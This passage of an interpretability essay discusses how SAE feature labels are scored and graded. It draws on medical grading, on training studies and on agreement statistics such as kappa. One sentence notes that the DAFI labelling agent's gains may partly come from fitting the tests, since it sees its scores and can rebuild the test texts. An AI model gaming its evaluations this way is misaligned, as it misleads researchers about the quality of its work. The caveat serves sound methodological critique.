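Suppose feature 9,214, the invented "delays" feature, is labelled "delays". It activates on nine of ten positive examples, so coverage is 0.9. It stays inactive on six of ten boundary examples, so boundary rejection is 0.6. The other four are changes of plan, such as "We moved the meeting forward to Tuesday" and "The 9.40 to Leeds is cancelled". The input score is the harmonic mean of coverage and boundary rejection, 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72. This is lower than the ordinary average of 0.75 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower number. The label fails because DAFI requires at least 0.8 for both coverage and boundary rejection. It would still fail if boundary rejection were 0.72, even though the input score would then be 0.80.

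The boundary test catches labels that are narrower than the feature. "Late trains in Yorkshire" would score well on coverage alone, because every sentence about a late train in Yorkshire activates the feature. The four failures suggest a wider label, such as "changes to a schedule". DAFI's usual repair is to add exclusions to the description, which helps when a vague description seems to include the boundary examples. Here it would make the label worse, because "delays, but not cancellations" excludes something the feature responds to. The boundary examples also have to be close in meaning to the label. A soup recipe would probably leave the feature inactive, but it couldn't help anyone choose between "delays" and "changes to a schedule".

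A label's score therefore depends on which neighbouring texts the testers think of, so anyone who publishes a boundary score should publish the boundary examples with it. For each label, DAFI also recalculates how strongly a feature must respond to count as active, so two labels for the same feature may have to meet different standards. A fixed threshold would make their scores easier to compare.

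For the output description, DAFI amplifies the feature and records how much the model's score for each possible next token rises or falls. The description earns points equal to the share of the total rise that it covers, and loses points for any token it covers whose score fell. It needs at least 0.5 to pass. Suppose that "apologies" covers 70% of the total rise for feature 9,214 and none of the tokens that fell, so it scores 0.7. "Polite phrases" covers the same tokens but also wrongly predicts a rise for "thanks", whose score fell by an amount equal to 30% of the total rise, so it scores 0.4 and fails.

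An AI judge then rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. A 3 means the connection is plausible but weakly supported, and a 4 means representative evidence from both ends supports a clear connection. A connection without support gets a 1 and one that the evidence contradicts gets a 2, though many people would consider the contradicted one worse. Both fail, so this order can't change a verdict, but it makes average scores harder to interpret.

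DAFI's first explanations passed all three tests for 20 of 250 features. After up to ten rounds of revision, explanations for 200 features passed. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the tests, since the agent sees its scores and can rebuild both the test texts and the explanation.

There is a stronger case for judging both a feature's input and its output. Among 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, only 29% had the same meaning in both. In 64%, the meanings differed but were connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The other 7% had no clear connection. One responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". For most of these features, a label based only on activating examples would have missed the feature's effect on the output.

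### Grading methods and claims

Researchers can also write rating rules for their own conclusions. Joshi and colleagues did so with a codebook that grades both the method behind a claim and the wording of the claim. Level 1 is observational and covers methods such as reading activating examples. Level 2 is interventional and includes ablation and activation patching. Level 3 is counterfactual and requires evidence about what would have happened in a particular case, or evidence that a mechanism is necessary or the only one. The wording of a claim determines its level, and the gap is the number of levels by which the claim exceeds the method. Applied to invented claims about feature 9,214, the codebook gives:

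| Evidence | Claim | Method level | Claim level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | "9,214 activates on texts about delays" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activating examples | "9,214 represents delays" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ablation | "Ablating 9,214 makes apologies less likely" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ablation | "9,214 controls apologies" | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The codebook also covers awkward cases. "May represent" gets the same level as "represents", and the annotator records the hedge by reporting lower confidence. If a paper uses several methods, the annotator grades each claim against the method that directly supports it.

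Five calibration papers, with written reasons for their grades, serve as anchor examples. Joshi and colleagues name the two whose wording matches their evidence. In these, Chaudhary and Geiger evaluate SAEs, and Kramár and colleagues test probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) for monitoring a model in use. The other three are anonymous and illustrate common ways of claiming more than the evidence supports. One calls the components it found "the circuit", as if there could be no other. Another says that a model "stores" facts in places where editing the weights changes its answers. The last claims to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm.

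Claude Opus 4.5 applied the codebook to 186 claims from 50 papers, with humans checking part of its work. Of the 185 claims it could grade, 99 (53.5%) used stronger language than the method supported. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Twelve of the 99 were too strong only because they used conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and if those count as harmless, the share falls to 47%. Claims in abstracts exceeded the evidence about as often as claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

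To check consistency, seven AI models, including Opus 4.5, graded every claim separately with the same codebook and calibration papers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for claims. Joshi and colleagues had set a target of above 0.6 for both beforehand, and only the methods figure met it. All seven models gave the same grade to 70% of the methods but only 34% of the claims. The lower agreement on claims isn't surprising, because the codebook can list ablation as interventional, whereas people use "represents" in several senses.

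The grading procedure affects the result as well as the codebook. When Opus 4.5 graded the same claims again with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of them, compared with 53.5% in the interactive sessions that produced the main result. Joshi and colleagues call 47–54% the robust range, but a range that starts at about 42% would better reflect the uncertainty. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", one of the most common verbs. Its codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A researcher could therefore follow the checklist and still have a two-level gap under the codebook.

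Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It measures how strongly a reader could take the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their results are correct. For example, several groups have replicated the findings of the anonymous paper about an algorithm, despite its strong language. The warning is fair, but people who read only the abstract of such a paper can't be expected to know that "encodes" is sometimes just a convention.

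### Fine and coarse categories

A short version of the ILO classification keeps only the four main categories of profusion and a single letter for shape and size. People who write rating rules for features must also choose how much detail to require. Fewer categories seem likely to produce more agreement, and the ratings from the two people who checked DAFI's explanations at first appear to confirm this. Their kappa was 0.826 when they decided whether a connection passed, compared with the 0.576 mentioned earlier for sorting connections into "Equivalent", "Shift" and "Break".

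However, the same two people also rated plausibility from 1 to 5, and reached 0.841 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Neighbouring grades on a five-point scale mean almost the same thing, while "Equivalent" and "Shift" are supposed to be distinct kinds of connection. That distinction is hard to see in the examples. A feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as Equivalent, but one that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" counts as Shift.

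Merging categories doesn't improve agreement if raters disagree about the one boundary that remains. When Joshi and colleagues reduced the rating of each gap's size to a yes or no, agreement among the AI models hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.55.

If the categories form an ordered scale, raters should usually record the finer judgment. A researcher can reduce the ILO's twelve steps to four by dropping the second figure, but can't tell from a 2 alone whether the doctor hesitated. Raters of features could choose between "no fit", "loose fit", "good fit" and "clean fit", each with a few standard features for comparison, and add a second choice if they seriously considered one. A feature with 15 fitting texts out of 20 might be rated "good/loose". If the categories differ in kind, it seems better to have only a few and to collect anchor examples from both sides of each border.

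### Fixed categories and free description

Most feature labels are free descriptions. This suits a young field, because a fixed list made today could leave out the right answer. But free descriptions are hard to compare. If one rater writes "delays" and another writes "late events", someone has to decide whether the labels mean the same thing. Free descriptions can also lack detail. The experts in McCann's data could write whatever they liked, yet they reused labels so often that they in effect created their own coarse categories, without definitions or agreed boundaries.

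The ILO classification combines fixed categories with free text. Readers use fixed codes for expected findings, and if they choose "od" (other disease), they have to explain it in a comment. DAFI also combines the two, using free descriptions for what activates a feature and what it promotes, and three fixed types for connections.

A form for rating features could begin with a short list of kinds, such as "single word", "grammatical form", "topic", "several meanings", "no pattern" and "other". The rater would then add a label in their own words, and would have to write a comment if they chose "other". Researchers could count and compare the fixed answers, and could add a new kind to the list if many comments under "other" described the same thing. For feature 9,214, the form might read "topic; good/loose fit; changes to a schedule", with a comment that the feature is also active on the command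 "sleep" in computer code.

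## Teaching people to apply the rules

Rating rules only work if people can recognise what the rules describe. A doctor can memorise the ILO's definition of profusion and still overlook the marks on an X-ray, and a new researcher can know what "loose fit" means without noticing what twenty texts have in common. Medical schools and hospitals teach this skill through practice on real cases, and several experiments have measured how well that works. Interpretability researchers have courses and mentors, but there is very little evidence on how much these improve their judgment.

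### How professionals learn to see

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described a medical student taking a course in chest X-rays. The student watches shadows on a screen in a darkened room while a radiologist discusses them with assistants in technical language. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches between them, and suspects the experts of making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs. The student learns the vocabulary and learns to see the details at the same time, since neither makes much sense without the other.

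In *Professional Vision* (1994), the anthropologist Charles Goodwin described how experts teach others to see what they see. In one of his examples, archaeologists compared soil with a colour chart and scratched lines in the dirt around the stains left by old wooden posts. The lines showed students what their teacher saw, and the teacher could correct the lines that students drew themselves. Goodwin's other example is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers who had beaten Rodney King. An expert for the defence took the jury through a video of the beating frame by frame and classified small movements of King's body as signs of aggression. The jury acquitted the officers of nearly all charges. Pointing and naming can therefore teach people to see what the teacher wants them to see, even when the teacher is wrong.

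Trainee radiologists and pathologists report on real cases, and a senior colleague checks their reports and points out what they missed. Trainees also need to compare similar cases, because different diseases can look alike. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica et al., 2023) shows samples of an abnormal growth and a chronic inflammation of the skin that look very similar in places. A learner who has studied only one of them can't know which details tell them apart. After training, radiologists rarely lack cases. According to the same paper, an average radiologist has to interpret an image every three or four seconds for eight hours to finish a day's work.

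A large volume of practice isn't enough, however. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the quick and often excellent decisions of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer signs that the expert can notice and that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom find out which diseases they missed.

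### Training doctors to agree with specialists

Many training experiments use specialists' opinions as the standard, so they measure agreement. In 2001 the Swedish pathologist Lars Egevad reported that reference images could make Gleason grading, the standard way of grading prostate cancer, more reproducible. Flach, Egevad and colleagues later tested an online course with 42 Dutch pathologists, who graded ten images before and after it (*Use of the ISUP e-learning module improves interrater reliability*, 2024). A panel of 24 specialists had already graded the images, as in the Pathology Imagebase. The pathologists' agreement with one another rose from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.74. Five pathologists, who had all agreed relatively poorly with the panel at the start, moved significantly closer to it, and one moved significantly further away.

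These gains are modest, and the pathologists may have remembered some of the images, since they graded the same ten both times. The experiment had no later test of whether the improvement lasted.

A Japanese study, *Review by urological pathologists improves the accuracy of Gleason grading* (Nakai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2015), gave general pathologists feedback during their ordinary work. It followed biopsies from 755 patients over two years. General pathologists graded each biopsy first. Two specialists then graded it without knowing the first result, and the general pathologists received the specialists' reports. According to *Reproducibility of Oxford Scoring in IgA Nephropathy*, an article on grading kidney biopsies that cites the study as a model, the two sets of grades matched in 47.5% of cases in the first six months and 78.7% in the last six, and kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

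Every case was new, so the pathologists can't have improved by remembering earlier ones, though a change in the mix of cases could explain part of the gain. The gain built up over two years of continuing feedback, so we don't know what would happen if the reports stopped. The "accuracy" in the study's title means agreement with two specialists. If those two had graded some kinds of cancer too severely, the general pathologists would have learned to do the same.

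Berg, Bassett and colleagues (2002) measured agreement and accuracy separately in a study of mammograms (breast X-rays). They tested 23 practising doctors before and after a day of lectures on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which gives radiologists standard terms for what they see and numbered categories for what to do about it. Category 3, for example, means that a finding has less than a 2% chance of being cancer and the patient should return in six months. Category 5 means that the chance is above 95% and the patient needs a biopsy. The test contained 54 lesions, 19 of which had turned out to be cancer. Three experienced specialists had agreed on a description and a category for each lesion.

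| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the specialists on the edges of masses (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on the form of calcium deposits (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on the final category (kappa) | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Cancers recommended for biopsy | 73% | 88% |
| Benign lesions recommended for biopsy | 43% | 51% |

Agreement improved, except on how calcium deposits were distributed. The average doctor also recommended biopsies for about three more of the 19 cancers and about three more of the 35 benign lesions. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a doctor finds a random cancer more suspicious than a random benign lesion, showed no net change. The doctors had probably lowered their threshold for recommending a biopsy without getting much better at distinguishing cancers from benign lesions.

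A lower threshold may still be good for patients, because missing a cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. But a course for people who rate features could bring their scores closer to the teacher's simply by making everyone more lenient, and nobody would notice unless the test included labels known to be wrong. The effects of the BI-RADS course seem to have lasted, since 11 of the doctors retook the test two to three months later and showed no significant decline. With so few people, though, a moderate decline could easily have been missed.

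Lectures don't always achieve even this much. *Quality of the interpretation of diagnostic mammographic images* (Koch and Castro, 2010) evaluated a nine-class BI-RADS course with 53 physicians in Rio de Janeiro. Average marks rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 for describing lesions and from 5.1 to 5.3 for choosing the category. The test used only ten cases, and the projector was too blurry to show suspicious calcium deposits, so a better test might have found more improvement. One common mistake, reporting normal lymph nodes as diseased, became rarer after the teachers noticed it in the first group and could point it out to later ones. That correction resembled the case-by-case feedback the Japanese pathologists received.

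### Practice with immediate feedback

Other courses drop most of the lecturing and have learners answer one case after another. *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (Krasne, Hillman and colleagues, 2013) tested such a program with first- and second-year medical students. DiGirolamo and colleagues, who later used the same program, describe how it works. The learner sees a picture of skin tissue and chooses between "normal" and four kinds of disease process. The program immediately gives the right answer and, if the tissue is diseased, highlights where the disease shows. It then uses the learner's speed and accuracy to decide which category to show next, and it shows at least three other images before repeating a category. Once the learner gives three quick, correct answers in a row for a category, the program stops showing it.

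DiGirolamo and colleagues report that about 17 minutes of this training raised the students' accuracy by about 13%. Accuracy here means giving the answers stored in the program. Krasne and colleagues found that scores on a delayed test were still well above the starting level. According to the vendor's page, Insight LT's *Histopathology PALM Training*, most of the improvement lasted six to seven weeks.

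DiGirolamo and colleagues trained 20 undergraduates with no medical background on the same program and then showed them tissue images for half a second each. The students could tell normal from abnormal tissue, and name the kind of disease, more often than chance. Parts of this ability were related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like. The researchers therefore suggest teaching the normal appearance directly, as Grashey tried to do with his atlas of harmless variants.

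The best-designed of these experiments involved Danish family doctors. In *Improving Skin Cancer Diagnostics Through a Mobile App*, Nervil, Ternov and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned them to train with a phone app or carry on as usual. Those with the app had eight days to diagnose 500 skin lesions from photographs. After each answer, the app showed the correct diagnosis, which a laboratory or at least two clinicians had confirmed, and offered a page of explanation. The doctors then had to stop using the app for eight days before taking a final test with 12 new cases.

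The 82 doctors who completed the training arm improved from 52.0% to 66.4% correct, a gain of nearly two questions out of 12. The 33 in the comparison group didn't improve. The gain was on new cases and lasted at least a week. The researchers did not measure whether the doctors also agreed with one another more. Fourteen of the 96 doctors assigned to the app never took the final test, and if they were less motivated, the true effect is somewhat smaller. The trained doctors spent about two and a half hours on cases and 41 minutes reading, so the trial can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the explanations.

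Before the training, doctors with more years of experience in diagnosing skin lesions did no better on the test than the others. A plausible explanation is that their experience did not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because a family doctor who sends a patient to a specialist, or decides that a mole is harmless, may never learn the true diagnosis.

### What pigeons learned from feedback

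Some visual distinctions can be learned from feedback without explanation. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, showed pigeons pictures of breast tissue on a touchscreen. The birds pecked one coloured button for benign tissue and another for malignant tissue, and received food if they were right. After a mistake, they saw the same picture again until they chose correctly. Four birds trained on colour pictures went from 50% to 85% correct in 15 days.

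The researchers tested whether the birds had only memorised the pictures by mixing in new ones. They rewarded either answer to the new pictures, so the test itself couldn't teach the birds which answers were right. The birds got 85% of the new pictures right, compared with 87% of the familiar ones. Other birds, trained on pictures without differences in colour and brightness, also learned their training set but did worse on new pictures. Colour must have helped the first group, although it isn't what makes tissue malignant. Learners can become accurate by relying on such accidental clues, and will then fail on cases where the clues are missing.

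Pigeons learned to detect small calcium deposits on mammograms and got about 72% of new images right, against 84% of familiar ones. Telling benign masses from malignant ones was much harder. After 80 days of training, four birds averaged 74% on familiar masses and 44% on new ones, which is no better than guessing. They had memorised the pictures, even though their feedback was as prompt and clear as in the other tasks. The differences are subtle even for radiologists, and each bird had trained on only 20 examples. A test that used only familiar pictures would have suggested that the birds had modestly succeeded. People who train feature raters should therefore test them on new features, as well as on new texts for the features they practised with.

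Levenson and colleagues measured accuracy against diagnoses made by a pathologist or confirmed by biopsy. They did not test the birds again after a long break.

### How interpretability researchers learn

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored many newcomers, recommends learning in three stages. In the first, which should take no more than a month, the learner builds a small transformer and practises the main techniques, including activation patching, using SAEs and reading activating examples. In the second, the learner spends two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each. These don't have to produce anything worth publishing, but the learner should spend at least an hour after each one reviewing what worked and what went wrong. In the third, the learner takes on larger projects, still in sprints of one to two weeks, and pays more attention to choosing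 problems and writing up the results.

ARENA, a course with free online materials, covers much of the first stage. It teaches programming for AI safety research through exercises with automatic tests. For later stages, many newcomers look for a mentor through programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with established AI safety researchers for a few months. Mentors are supposed to help with research taste, the intuitions a researcher uses to judge which ideas are promising. Chris Olah has suggested developing it by writing down some research ideas, asking a mentor to rate them from 1 to 10, and discussing the ratings.

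Programming exercises meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Code behaves regularly, and an automatic test shows within seconds whether it works. Mini-projects also give some quick feedback. Nanda thinks learners should try to make a new graph every few minutes, and change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. But a graph can look just as convincing when the interpretation is wrong. Reviewing the project afterwards helps learners notice wasted time and bugs, but if they misunderstood what a feature does, they may well repeat the mistake in the review.

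Sprints provide far fewer chances to learn from results. Someone who works in two-week sprints all year completes about 25, whereas the Danish doctors could diagnose 500 lesions in eight days. Researchers also seldom know by the end of a sprint whether their interpretation was true. If it was wrong, other researchers may find the mistake years later, or never look for it.

A mentor can respond much sooner, so mentoring resembles the specialists' reports in the Japanese study. It will probably bring the student's judgments closer to the mentor's. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends on how the mentor learned to judge, and most mentors learned in a field where few interpretations have ever been definitively checked. The same applies to the exercise with research ideas. Learning to predict a mentor's ratings teaches the student something useful about the mentor, but the student can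 find out whether the ratings were good only by seeing how the ideas turn out.

Nanda partly recognises the problem. He advises learners to start with skills that give fast feedback and to leave research taste for later. He also warns that novices often become convinced of an idea well before they can recognise a bad one.

The regularity condition is relatively easy to meet. A released model responds to the same text in the same way every time, so a learner can in principle discover which text patterns predict a feature's activity. Intuitions formed on one model may still fail on another, or on a different SAE for the same model. Feedback is the larger problem, at least while learners only look at examples and write labels.

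### Can people predict what a network responds to?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested a simple part of this skill by asking people to predict the responses of units in InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the activation atlas. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly, and on the other side nine that activated it least, with two new photographs in between. They had to choose the photograph that also activated the unit strongly and say how confident they were. They then saw the right answer.

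The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program had generated to push the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks made predictions for 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and took about 3.7 seconds less. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

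The second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people, who were told only that a "computer program" had favourite images. The experts did not do significantly better (p = .44). With the same display as before, participants were right on 72% of trials with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

This experiment also varied the number and kind of reference images. Accuracy was 73% when participants saw a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% when they saw nine strongly activating images and nine of the least activating ones. Some participants explained that the least activating images helped them rule out one of the two choices. Contrast thus seems to help people interpret networks, as it does in medicine, although the number of strongly activating images also differed between the two conditions.

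The advantage of photographs is convincing because every participant worked with both kinds of image and the difference was large. The evidence comparing experts with lay people is much weaker. For the display with nine images of each kind, the published error margins imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. If it was 8, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between ten experts and 13 lay people would be about ±7 points. Averaging over all four displays makes the comparison more precise, but it could still miss a real advantage of a few points. With photographs, people were right nine times out of ten, which left experts little room to do better.

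The result also depends on who counted as an expert. Participants qualified if they were familiar with image-recognition networks or had worked with them. Few of them are likely to have spent months predicting the responses of units and checking the answers, so there was little reason, by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, to expect them to do better than lay participants. Lay participants also received feedback after every trial and said that it helped them find new strategies, so they may have caught up during the experiment. The study shows that general knowledge of neural networks gives people no large advantage in this task, but it leaves open what training in the task itself could do.

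The researchers made the task as easy as they could, because they wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best. One of the two photographs always activated the unit strongly and the other hardly at all, so participants could often answer by looking for a resemblance. They didn't have to name the pattern, decide whether there was one, or choose between "delays" and "changes to a schedule". Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies could rely on lay participants instead of experts. This seems reasonable for matching images, but it would be a mistake to extend it to writing labels or judging what an ablation proves.

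A follow-up shows how much the difficulty of the task matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph, covered a different place in each with a square patch, and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66 to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. People who can match whole images may have only a vague idea of which part of the image matters. The study had 323 online participants, but its only experts were its two first authors, so we can't tell from it whether expertise helps with harder questions.

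### A training sequence with feedback

The method of these experiments could also serve for teaching. A computer can measure a feature's activity on any text almost instantly, so learners who predict it can find out at once whether they were right. Exercises could begin with such predictions and move on to judgments that are harder to check:

| Exercise | What the learner does | Source of the feedback |
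|---|---|---|
| Matching | Chooses which of two new texts activates a feature more strongly | Measured activity |
| Labelling | Writes a label, then uses it to predict activity on ten new texts | Measured activity |
| Contrasting | Writes texts that would distinguish between two possible labels | Measured activity |
| Intervening | Predicts how ablating the feature will change the model's output | Result of the ablation |
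| Explaining | Explains a circuit that someone has planted in a network | The known design |
| Grading | Rates the fit of a label or the strength of a claim | The votes of a panel |

In the contrasting exercise, a learner who can't decide whether feature 9,214 stands for "delays" or "changes to a schedule" could write a sentence about a cancelled train and run it through the network. The learner sees within seconds whether the sentence activates the feature, without waiting for a teacher's opinion. In the next exercise, a prediction about ablation may fail even though the label was good, and that failure is also useful feedback.

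The exercises should include features of all strengths and kinds, as well as cases with no pattern. Learners should see new cases each time and practice difficult types more often, as in the program for medical students. They should state their confidence before they see the answer, so they learn to calibrate it.

Grading comes last because learners can't check their grades against the network. Feedback should include the panel members' reasons as well as their votes, and teachers should make clear that the exercise trains agreement with the panel. Learners who have already seen their own confident predictions fail may be less inclined to treat the panel's majority view as the truth.

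Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of training in interpretability, so it is unclear whether this sequence would work better than mini-projects and a good mentor. A first trial could give two randomly chosen groups the same features to label and show the correct answers to only one group. Both groups would then label new features straight after training and again two months later. The researchers should report accuracy, agreement and the share of "no pattern" cases that each group wrongly labelled, which would reveal a shift in threshold like the one among the mammogram readers. If individual scores again had a standard deviation of about 8 points, the trial would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points.

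## Measuring agreement and finding the causes of disagreement

A trial of training would have to report how much people agree. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, but this can mislead. Two observers who say yes to nearly everything will agree on most cases, even if neither reads the examples carefully. Kappa and related statistics correct for this, but they don't show why people disagree. Researchers need to know why before they choose a remedy, because anchor examples can help when two people demand different amounts of evidence but do little when they notice different things.

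### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. To see how it works, suppose Anna and Ben independently judge, for each feature in two batches of 100, whether its label fits. Nearly all the labels in one batch are good, and the other batch is mixed.

| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the label fits | 80 | 45 |
| Both say it doesn't | 5 | 40 |
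| Only Anna says it fits | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben says it fits | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the mostly good batch, Anna says yes to 90 features and Ben to 85. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes to 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the features and both would say no to 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. They would therefore agree on 78% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved. With A for observed agreement and C for chance agreement,

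κ = (A − C) / (1 − C) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

In the mixed batch, Anna says yes to 55 features and Ben to 50, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50%, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Anna and Ben disagree on 15 features in each batch, but the kappas differ because the batches differ in prevalence, which is how common each answer is. When almost every answer is yes, chance agreement is high and there is little room to exceed it. The low kappa is still informative, because Anna and Ben rejected 20 labels between them in the mostly good batch and both rejected only five of those. This is little evidence that they recognise the same bad labels.

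With so few bad labels, the kappa of 0.32 is little evidence either way about whether observers can spot them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.58, whereas the interval for the kappa of 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. Estimates of agreement are often this imprecise for rare categories. *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, a study of brain recordings, reported agreement of 0.98 on a related scale for one common pattern. For several rare patterns, agreement was about zero, with intervals from roughly −0.3 to 0.3, probably because the 34 recordings contained too few examples. A researcher who wants to know whether observers can spot bad labels should include many bad labels in the test.

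Reporting agreement separately for yes and no also helps. In the mostly good batch, Anna and Ben gave 175 yes answers between them, and 160 of those (91%) matched the other person's. Only 10 of their 25 no answers (40%) matched. In the mixed batch, 86% of yes answers and 84% of no answers matched.

Some researchers use a version of kappa by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. For the mostly good batch, this gives 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 22% instead of 78%, so Gwet's kappa is 0.81, while Cohen's is 0.32. For the mixed batch, both versions give 0.70. Because 0.81 and 0.32 would give readers very different impressions of the same 100 pairs of answers, researchers should name the version they use and publish the four counts, from which anyone can calculate the other versions.

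### Ordered scales and several observers

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On an ordered scale such as "no fit", "loose fit", "good fit" and "clean fit", an observer who chooses "good" instead of "clean" has made a smaller departure than one who chooses "no fit". Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

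A three-step disagreement on this scale counts as 1 with either linear or quadratic weights. A one-step disagreement counts as 1/3 with linear weights and 1/9 with quadratic weights.

Suppose Anna and Ben each grade 100 features on a four-grade scale and use each grade 25 times. They choose the same grade for 60 features and differ by one step on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is 0.47. Linear weights raise it to 0.68 and quadratic weights to 0.84. The weighted figures are reasonable because near misses matter less on a scale like this, but they can't be compared with an ordinary kappa for a yes-or-no question.

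Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa and works with any number of observers and several kinds of scale. It also allows missing ratings, so if five people each rate a different selection of features, every feature with at least two ratings contributes. For Anna and Ben's two batches, alpha is 0.32 and 0.70, the same as Cohen's kappa, because there are only two observers and neither skipped anything.

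Researchers often translate these figures into words. On a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, values up to 0.20 are "slight", those up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". The cutoffs are conventions, and even researchers who adopt them don't always follow them. *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020) cites this scale but calls a kappa of 0.487 "fair", although the scale makes it moderate, and calls another, 0.694, "substantial" in one place and "excellent" in another. The words also don't show whether agreement is high enough for a particular use. A kappa of 0.65 may be enough to estimate how many labels in an SAE are good, but too low for choosing the one feature that a safety monitor will rely on.

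### A benchmark from breast pathology

Results from medicine give a better idea of how much agreement to expect from trained people. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a test set of 240, making 6,900 diagnoses in total. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of the set, which followed published guidelines for studies of agreement. The biopsies fell into four categories: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal-looking cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The pathologists saw one slide per biopsy and had no time limit and no written definitions.

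Three internationally recognised specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. They first examined all 240 biopsies without seeing one another's answers, and agreed unanimously on 180. They settled the other 60 in discussion, over four full-day meetings. The specialists' own first diagnoses matched the final ones 90.3% of the time. The participants' diagnoses matched 75.3% of the time, with large differences between the categories:

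| Reference diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The overall figure is probably lower than in everyday practice, because the researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS. The figures for each category are more useful. Pathologists rarely disagreed about invasive cancer, but they matched the panel on less than half of the atypia cases. The specialists' own first diagnoses of atypia matched the final one only 80% of the time. Atypia lies between two other categories, so a pathologist can mistake it for either one.

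There was no evidence that the panel's categories predicted patients' health better than the participants' did. In 17 cases, the specialists had initially disagreed and the participants' most common diagnosis differed from the panel's final one. However, using the participants' diagnosis as the reference in those cases hardly changed the results.

Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. Whether a pathologist wanted a second opinion predicted agreement better than caseload did. Pathologists matched the panel on 63% of the cases where they wanted a second opinion and 82% of the rest. People who rate features should also be able to flag doubtful cases, so that a second observer can concentrate on those.

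When pathologists saw the same biopsies again after six months, they repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and only 53% of atypia cases, according to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. People who change their own answers can hardly be expected to agree reliably with a colleague, so a study of feature ratings should show each observer some of the same features twice.

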